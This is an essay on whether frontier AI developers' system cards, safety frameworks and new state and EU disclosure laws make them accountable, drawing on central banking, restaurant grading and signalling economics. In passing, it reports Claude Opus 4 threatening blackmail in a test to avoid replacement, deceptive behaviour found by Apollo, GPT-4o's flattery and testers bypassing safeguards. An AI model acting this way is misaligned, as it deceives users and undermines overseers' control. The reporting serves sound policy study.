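# Do transparency disclosures make frontier AI developers accountable to the public?

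## What AI developers publish and why central banks are the comparison

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes a document describing how its staff tested the model and what dangers they found. It also keeps a policy on its website stating which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. The companies began publishing these documents voluntarily, but California has required them since January 2026, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted their own rules.

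Accountability is one of the stated reasons for these laws. A California Assembly analysis called the state's bill a very light-touch measure that relies on transparency to secure both safety and accountability. That reasoning assumes that somebody reads the documents, understands them and can act on them. Most people affected by AI have no technical training. Direct evidence is limited because frontier developers have published disclosures for only a few years. Central banks offer a longer record. They too employ experts whose decisions affect almost everyone. They used to work in near secrecy, but since the 1990s they have put much effort into explaining themselves, and economists have studied how much of the explanation the public takes in.

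### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

The model card came first. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed it in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted anyone who released a trained model to attach a short account of what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The format has nine headings, including intended use, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations.

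One of the paper's example cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers who built the program wrote the card themselves, in about a page. They list sensible uses, such as finding the smiling pictures in a collection, and warn against using the program to judge emotion, because the labels in its data record only how a face looks. They also break the errors down by age and gender. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong more often than for other groups. A lay reader can follow nearly all of this, but nobody outside the team had to check it. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

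Unlike a smile detector, a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task that a user types in, so a one-page form has little room for everything that could go wrong. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a longer document, which it called a system card. The "system" is the model together with the filters, usage rules and monitoring around it. Anthropic later adopted the same name, while Google mostly kept "model card" for similar documents.

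Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is typical of what AI developers publish. The company's staff wrote it and released it with the models in May 2025. In more than a hundred pages, they describe how often the models refused harmful requests, how they behaved when given control of a computer, and what they did under pressure. In one invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace it with another model, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic also wrote that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and that it had therefore released the model with stricter safeguards than its predecessors.

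Some outsiders checked parts of that work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic included the advice in the system card and wrote that later training had largely dealt with the problem. But Apollo took part at Anthropic's invitation, and no public authority had to approve the card or the release.

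Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards under its safety framework, a policy it first published in September 2023 and applies to every model it builds. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the international summit it hosted that November. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed safety commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at 20.

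One such policy is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up its own development. In each area it defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. A model counts as High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A group of its staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them, so all of the checking happens inside the company.

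The contents of these policies have since become fairly standard. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that the nonprofit model evaluator wrote for an imaginary developer, covers how a developer identifies, analyses and accepts risks. A developer now states what it will do in its framework and gives its evidence that a particular model meets that standard in the system card. Developers also revise their frameworks, so the standard can change.

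### What the law requires

California's SB 53 made the practice mandatory. The law covers companies that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and places the heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main obligations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must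 also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card or model card can serve as this report.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore meet the risk-reporting duty without addressing biased output, false medical advice or the effect of chatbots on children, which are closer to what most people would ask about.

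SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this ban, withholds a required document, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The cap is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the larger developers.

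The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks is probably the most important part of the law, because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But developers still write the promise, and the legislature set no limit on the risk a model may pose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and empowering public bodies to verify their claims. The statute provides more for trust than for verification, since officials receive summaries and incident reports but nothing in the text of SB 53 gives them a right to test a model. According to CSIS, lawmakers added a requirement for third-party evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

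New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same framework and transparency report, and has the same ban on misleading statements. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Unlike California, New York also creates a dedicated office, within the Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and that developers pay for. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, and under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The act gives members of the public no right to sue.

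Illinois requires more checking. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the state's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first American law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. No other state provides a reader with this expertise and access. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, which it can do even if the framework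 is weak.

The European Union relies much more on officials. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Georgetown research centre CSET describes as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

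The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market, although the Office can allow a short delay. This report must contain much more than the reports that American laws require developers to publish. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Officials receive the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public gets summarised versions "as necessary".

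Until August 2, 2026, the Commission could only talk to developers about these duties. Now it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order safeguards and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, a power that none of the three state laws grants.

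| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Open to the public | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, list of filers | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
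| For officials | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Full Model Reports, incident reports |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

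In all three American states, the public can read what a developer concluded about its own model before release. If something goes badly wrong afterwards, the report goes to an emergency or financial services agency, and the states exempt it from their public records laws. California's legislature said that disclosing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials will publish anonymised, aggregated accounts each year, beginning in California by January 2027, so the public will have to learn which company had an accident from the company, a leak or a reporter.

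Many incidents will never be reported even to officials, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. Members of the public may also file incident reports. SB 53 requires officials to review developers' reports but lets them choose whether to review those from the public.

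### What it takes to hold someone to account

Transparency and accountability are different, though politicians and companies often use the words interchangeably. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, distinguished them in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article that researchers still use for a standard definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, a regulator or the voters. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. If any of these parts is missing, the relationship falls short of accountability. Bovens therefore treated openness as a useful but insufficient precondition, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any forum examining it.

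The Claude Opus 4 system card is a good test case for the definition. Anthropic published it before California's SB 53 existed, so the fairest test is to suppose that the same card appeared in 2026, with the law in force. Anthropic is clearly the actor, and publication works well as a way for it to give an explanation. The company is fairly candid in the card, where it reports the blackmail, prints Apollo's advice and explains why it went ahead.

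The forum is harder to identify, because the customers, researchers, journalists and civil servants who read system cards have no authority to summon the company and require an answer. The statute obliges developers to publish a way for ordinary people to contact them, but it does not oblige them to reply. If a reporter asks Anthropic why it trusted its later training to fix what Apollo had found, Anthropic can decline to comment.

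The public can judge Anthropic only in a loose sense. Any reader can decide that the company was careful or reckless, and a newspaper can say so. The Attorney General and the courts could give an official verdict, but only on whether the company misled anyone about catastrophic risk or broke its own framework. Neither question covers whether Anthropic should have released a model that resorts to blackmail in tests.

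The formal consequences have the same limits. A developer that honestly reports alarming results and releases the model anyway has broken no rule in California, provided that its framework allows the release. Bovens also counted informal consequences, such as reputational damage from bad publicity, which a system card can produce. But these depend on the public, or an intermediary such as a journalist or watchdog, understanding the card well enough to object to the right things, and on the objection harming the developer.

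The European Union has more of the elements of accountability, since the Commission's AI Office can question a developer, reach a judgement and impose a fine or a recall. But the office works from confidential reports, and citizens can see little of what passes between it and developers. The Commission calls its meetings with developers "technical compliance dialogues" and has said that they remain its preferred tool even now that it can compel answers. This arrangement may make developers accountable to the Commission, but whether it makes them accountable to the public depends on how well the public can hold the Commission to account.

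### From secrecy to explanation at central banks

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rates, mainly to control inflation. Its decisions affect what people pay on their mortgages and whether firms hire. Most of the people who hold these wide powers are economists and bankers who were appointed rather than elected. Many governments have made them independent of ministers, for fear that politicians would cut rates before elections.

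For most of the twentieth century these experts saw little reason to explain themselves. The motto of Montagu Norman, who ran the Bank of England between the wars, was "never explain, never excuse" (Kansoy and Mundy, 2025, *Central Bank Communication with Public*). The rate-setting committee of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, issued no statement after its meetings until February 1994, so traders had to infer its decisions from movements in market interest rates. As late as 2003 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, advised colleagues to be "very vague" when asked about policy (Daly, 2025, *Dynamic Central Bank Communication*).

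Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, writes that officials kept silent because they believed privacy allowed franker debate, spared the markets needless upsets and left officials free to change course. Many also thought a change in policy had to come as a surprise to have any effect. Frontier developers could give versions of the first three reasons for keeping their own deliberations private, and could add trade secrets and security.

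Two arguments overturned the old view. The economic argument was that people borrow, spend and set wages according to what they expect, so a central bank that can persuade them inflation will be low has already done part of the work of keeping it low. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, described monetary policy as "98 percent talk and 2 percent action". The democratic argument was that institutions outside the control of elected politicians owed the public a reasoned account of what they did. From May 1999 the Federal Reserve issued a statement after every scheduled meeting. It adopted an explicit inflation goal in January 2012, and it now publishes minutes and economic projections and holds press conferences. After the 2008 financial crisis, with interest rates already close to zero, the Federal Reserve and other central banks made heavy use of forward guidance, which means public statements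 about where rates are likely to go.

The crisis also led central banks, which had been talking mainly to investors, to address households. Kansoy and Mundy report that 113 central banks joined Twitter between 2008 and 2018. The Bank of England started to publish in layers, with detailed reports for specialists and short summaries with graphics for everyone else. Daly says this long move toward openness has improved public understanding and increased trust and accountability. But she is a senior official of the institution she is describing, and the research on households that Kansoy and Mundy review is less encouraging.

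### How far the comparison holds

AI developers resemble central banks in several ways. In both, a small number of specialists make decisions that greatly affect people who cannot assess the reasoning, and the specialists know far more than anyone who might question them. Both publish documents that must serve experts and lay readers alike. Both also promise how they will act in conditions that have not yet arisen. A central bank says how it will respond if inflation rises, and a developer says how it will respond if a model proves able to help build a weapon. The audience has to decide whether to believe these promises before it can see whether they are kept.

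However, central banks work within institutions that AI developers lack. The Bank of England illustrates most of them. Parliament gave the Bank its powers by statute, and the government sets its inflation target of 2 percent. A separate public body measures inflation every month. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank intends to do. Members of Parliament also question the Governor at regular public hearings. This arrangement meets nearly every part of Bovens's definition, although a central banker who misses the target rarely faces anything worse than uncomfortable questions.

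The inflation target matters most for lay readers. Someone who knows nothing about monetary theory can compare the 2 percent target with the latest figure and notice price changes at the supermarket. AI safety has no agreed unit, and each developer chooses its own danger thresholds, designs most of the tests and interprets the scores. The harms that the state laws single out are also rare by definition, so a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the precautions were good, whereas twelve monthly inflation figures are fairly good evidence of how well a central bank is doing. Results from central banks therefore probably overstate how well ordinary people can follow AI disclosures or check a developer's promises.

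Central banks and frontier AI developers also have different motives. A central bank is not run for profit and is not selling anything to the households it addresses. A frontier developer publishes its system card on the day it launches a product, in competition with rivals that do the same, so it has an interest in sounding reassuring. Evidence that people come to trust a public body that explains itself may not apply to a private company, and if it does, the trust may be less deserved.

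Other differences suggest that central bank results could be too pessimistic a guide to AI disclosure. A household that dislikes what its central bank says can do almost nothing with the information, because it cannot switch to a rival. Customers can leave an AI developer, and staff, investors and business clients can put pressure on it. Competitors also have the expertise and the incentive to expose a misleading claim. California's ban on misleading statements has no close counterpart in central banking, where forecasters are not fined even when they are badly wrong.

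Economists usually judge central bank communication by whether it moves inflation expectations across a whole population, because policy works through the spending and wage decisions of millions of people. Accountability can work with far fewer readers. A single journalist who notices that a system card contradicts a safety framework may be enough, if an official with the power to act is paying attention. So if central banks turn out to reach few households, that would count heavily against the idea that the public will read AI disclosures for itself, but much less against the idea that a few expert readers could hold developers to account on the public's behalf.

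## The case that disclosure makes developers accountable

Supporters of transparency rules think that a developer will take more care over safety if it has to describe its safety work in public, because outsiders can then compare it with other developers, criticise it and press it to change. Some developers support such rules too. In July 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed that the largest developers should have to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and release a system card with each new model. It also proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed such a lie.

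Anthropic argued against fixed technical standards because testing methods for models go out of date within months. It expected transparency to help the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and to give lawmakers evidence about whether to regulate further. A legal duty would also stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily. SB 53 follows much of this plan, although in 2026 Anthropic asked for more than transparency.

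Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month they proposed four measures they could both support, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, even if it had not released the model. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from a fault. It would also publish its safety case, its reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe, though no regulator would have to approve it. Finally, the law would protect whistleblowers.

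Ball and Kokotajlo's main argument was about democracy. The leading AI companies all said that the public should decide AI policy by deliberation, but Ball and Kokotajlo thought this impossible while the public, and even many experts, had no idea what the companies were building. They feared that only a few companies and senior officials might one day know that a very powerful system existed, so they wanted developers to announce capabilities early. Under Anthropic's plan and SB 53, however, the public doesn't see test results until the model comes out.

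Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a much narrower readership in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Governments would receive the most information, including details of training runs that had not yet begun. Other developers would receive reports on risks and safeguards, but only if they contributed their own. Independent experts would see similar material and advise both groups. The general public is not among the recipients, so this version of the case does not depend on whether lay people can understand a system card.

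### From publication to changed conduct

The three proposals rely on much the same sequence of events. A developer publishes what it has promised and what its tests found. Somebody compares the document with the developer's earlier promises, a rival's document or the model's behaviour. If something looks wrong, that person criticises the developer publicly or alerts an official. The developer then changes its conduct because it fears damage to its reputation, lost sales or stricter laws. It may even change before anyone complains. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to report test results could deter companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety.

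Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply this reasoning to the models that developers use for their own research. They argue that outsiders can check a company's later claims against its published statements, and that companies may copy a rival's better practices to look like the best in the industry. However, their most concrete examples are of outside testing. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. These examples are better evidence for inspection than for publication, because the testers had access to systems that the public never sees.

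Members of the public can take part in this sequence directly, by reading a disclosure and choosing a different product or complaining to a politician. They can also benefit when an intermediary reads it for them, which is mostly how company accounts work. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes how brokers, analysts and fund managers use the accounts to advise clients and choose investments. Companies watch investors' reactions closely because they quickly show up in the share price. Officials can be the readers too. American banks must publish figures on their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood, and regulators can consider those figures when a bank asks permission for a merger.

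Most advocates of AI transparency have the indirect route in mind. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that outside experts can find flaws that even a well-meaning company has missed. Its example is an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the company's own tests failed to catch. Outsiders might have caught it. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in the same article that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". But an AI analyst who spots a weak test has less power than a stock analyst who spots a weak balance sheet, because the AI analyst still has to find a journalist, a large customer or an official who will make the developer care.

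### Why silence should give a bad developer away

The sequence also depends on developers publishing bad news as well as good. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) explained why developers might do so without being forced, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. Economists call the result unravelling.

Suppose that AI developers are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100 for how safe their models are. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all of them stay silent, the public can only assume that each one is average, with a score of 50. The developer with a score of 100 then gains 50 points of reputation by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. A developer with a score of 40 prefers to stay silent, since the public overestimates its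 safety.

But once the developers above 50 have published, the public knows that the silent ones score between 0 and 50 and assumes an average of 25. The public now underrates a silent developer with a score of 40 by 15 points, so that developer publishes. The best of those who remain then publish for the same reason.

| Round | Scores of the silent developers | Score the public assumes | Who gains by publishing |
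|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Those above 6.25 |

After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 1 are still silent. The public can infer from their silence that they scored low, so it knows every score without any law requiring disclosure.

Grossman showed that the result holds even without competition. He imagined a single seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says the box contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing has to accept the price of an empty box. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response is to reveal everything.

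If the unravelling argument held in full, a duty to publish would add nothing to a ban on lying. SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal contain both, which is probably wise because the conditions for unravelling are hard to meet.

Buyers have to be able to verify the claim easily, as they can when they open a box of apples and count them. A customer cannot check whether a model would help make a biological weapon. The threat of a penalty for false statements may partly make up for this, if an official can discover the falsehood.

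Disclosure also has to be easy, and that includes making the reader understand what is disclosed. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who has done important research on ulcers. Explaining it properly to a patient might take the equivalent of four years of medical school. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the patient could not verify so vague a claim. A developer writing for the public has the same difficulty. Few people will follow the details of its tests, but a simpler claim, such as that the model is its safest yet, is hard to check.

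Lastly, readers have to notice silence and distrust it, which requires them to know that the developer has something to withhold. The apple seller has counted the apples, but a developer that has never run a particular test has no result to hide, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is concealing one. In 2025, according to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. For those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. Under strict unravelling, both companies would have published on time, because they would have expected customers to assume the worst about their models, but they evidently expected silence to do them little harm.

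Laboratory evidence suggests that that expectation is reasonable. In a simple game studied by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player, the sender, had private information and decided whether to reveal it to another, the receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was far from complete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

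The receivers' mistake persisted "in the absence of repeated feedback", and ordinary AI users get little feedback of this kind because they seldom find out what a missing test result would have shown. A specialist who reads every system card can at least notice when a test reported in the previous one is missing. Grossman and Milgrom's argument is therefore more plausible for intermediaries than for the general public.

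### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from restaurants. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had been visiting restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection on a card in the window. The card showed an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70.

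For *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie collected the results of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and matched them with tax records of the restaurants' sales. They could compare restaurants before and after the cards arrived in January 1998. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, so they could also compare places where it was compulsory with places where it was still voluntary.

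Compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by an average of 4.4 points, or about 5 percent. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its sales. Afterwards, sales rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A, worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. They rose by only 0.7 percent at those with a B and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. Disclosure worked directly in this case, as diners read the cards and changed their behaviour, and restaurants responded.

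Where display was voluntary, restaurants with no card in the window did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie thought press coverage had led diners to believe the cards were compulsory everywhere, so diners assumed that a restaurant without one was still waiting for its inspection. Hygiene scores still rose by 3.25 points under voluntary display, but owners may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

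The finding on illness has since been challenged. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used hospital records going back to 1983 and found that a severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards appeared, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When they applied Jin and Leslie's method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, defended the decline relative to central and northern California but conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but one would expect the same result if the cards had done nothing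 for public health.

Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the results on scores and sales, so the evidence that diners responded still stands. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now weaker. After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie themselves concluded that inspectors were probably overlooking a fault or two to let restaurants reach an A. They had relied largely on the hospital figures to show that hygiene had also improved. Other cities have had similar problems. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group, it found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

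### What a system card shares with a grade card

The founders of that Harvard group made the Los Angeles cards their model of "targeted transparency", in which a government makes organisations publish comparable facts for a particular public purpose. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen such policies and warned that they were often ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. Their chapter *What Makes Transparency Work?* attributes the success of the Los Angeles cards to features that most disclosures lack. The letter grade is simple, hangs in the window where people see it as they decide where to eat, and comes from a public health inspector rather than the restaurant.

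Where a disclosure appears affects how people respond to it. San Francisco's restaurant inspection scores were already public when researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to add them to restaurants' Yelp pages. *Digitizing Disclosure*, the researchers' paper on the project, reports that the Yelp postings reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received the warning became less likely to receive another.

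AI disclosures have almost none of these features. A system card is long, has no overall grade, and does not appear when somebody opens a chatbot to ask about a rash or a tax return. The developer produces it, and the results may not be comparable with another company's. Even the outside auditors in Illinois will not rank one company's models against another's.

Intermediaries could supply some of what is missing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose, and a newspaper could print a ranking of safety practices. But a good summary grade needs agreement on what to measure. Leslie warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that grades would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want the lowest price and others the best care. He also expected insurers to try to raise their grades even where the criteria did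 not suit them. AI users also want many different things from a model, and a developer could easily train a model to do well on the tests that determined its grade.

Diners can protect themselves from food poisoning by avoiding a C-grade restaurant, but people who avoid a model that could help terrorists are no safer, because terrorists can still use it. So even people who understood AI disclosures perfectly would have less reason than diners to act on them as customers. Pressure over catastrophic risk has to come mainly from voters, officials and companies worried about their reputations. Company accounts are a closer comparison for AI disclosures than restaurant grade cards because professionals read them, though accounts follow a standard format and system cards do not.

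Professional readers have already found a use for at least one AI disclosure. In November 2026 OpenAI released a program that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, with a model card. Such programs find images that do not match any in existing databases, and their makers had published very little about how well they worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* that specialists now had the information they needed to use such a system as effectively as possible. One co-author, Margaret Mitchell, had led the 2019 paper that proposed model cards.

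The card reported that in OpenAI's tests, the program's main signal caught about 61 percent of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that accuracy figures help an organisation decide how suspicious an image must look before the program flags it and when to have a person check. Developers and researchers can also use these figures to see what most needs fixing.

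The people who can use this information work for technology platforms, government agencies and child protection charities. They already know what a detection rate is, and they have to make a decision that depends on it. The program also does a single job, like the smile detector in Mitchell's original paper, so its card can show how often it fails and for whom. Parents and children may benefit even if they never hear of the card.

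Comparison is still impossible because other makers of these programs have not published cards. Rodriguez and her co-authors think it reasonable to expect similar racial gaps in rival programs, and they want every provider to investigate. They credit OpenAI for revealing its own gap and say it should now find the cause and show improvement.

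## The case that disclosure mainly signals responsibility

A careless developer can publish a system card almost as easily as a careful one, so sceptics conclude that disclosures mostly serve the companies. A long safety report can help a developer recruit researchers, win over cautious business customers and persuade legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary, even if nobody reads past the summary. Many of the people who write these reports probably care a great deal about safety, but a reader cannot tell from the report whether the managers who decide on releases care as much.

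### When a signal carries information

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gave economists a standard way to analyse this problem. Spence asked how employers could tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. A degree could signal ability even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to earn, because less able people would decide it was not worth the effort. Companies can send signals too. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper on the work for which Spence shared that year's economics prize, gives the example of managers who pay dividends despite the extra tax to show that their firm is very profitable.

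Suppose that one AI developer is careful about safety, another is careless, and readers cannot tell them apart. Publishing a system card costs either developer 2 units, and a reputation for care is worth 5. Both gain 3 by publishing, so both publish, and readers still cannot tell which one is careful. Now suppose that an outside tester checks each card. The careless developer must either do the safety work it has neglected or risk exposure, which raises its cost to 8. Only the careful developer still gains by publishing, so readers can infer that a developer that publishes a card is careful.

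| | Cost of publishing | Goodwill | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either developer, no outside check | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Careful developer, outside check | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Careless developer, outside check | 8 | 5 | −3 |

The signal works only if publishing a card costs the careful developer less than the goodwill is worth and costs the careless developer more. Making cards longer or more expensive for everyone does not help, because developers who face the same cost make the same choice. If a card cost each of them 4, both would still publish, and if it cost 6, neither would.

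Readers may eventually realise that every developer publishes a card and give less credit for it. If they think half of all developers are careful, a card is worth 2.5 to each. Both developers still publish, because 2.5 is more than the cost and readers would assume that a developer without a card was careless. But the careful developer now gains only 0.5, compared with 3 under an outside check, so it should be willing to pay up to 2.5 for the check.

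The careless developer's extra cost of 6 could come from a 30 percent chance that a tester exposes its exaggerations, at a loss of 20. Fines alone may be too small to stop it from publishing. If each unit in the example were a million dollars, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 would be 1. Even if the state were certain to catch the careless developer, its cost would rise only to 3, and it would still publish. The rest of the extra cost would have to come from lost customers or damage to its reputation.

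Game theorists contrast costly signals with cheap talk, which means statements that cost nothing to make, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be verified by a third party such as a court. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that such statements can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A customer can believe a developer who warns against using a model to calculate drug doses, because neither wants an accident, but has less reason to believe the developer's assurance that the model is safe enough to sell.

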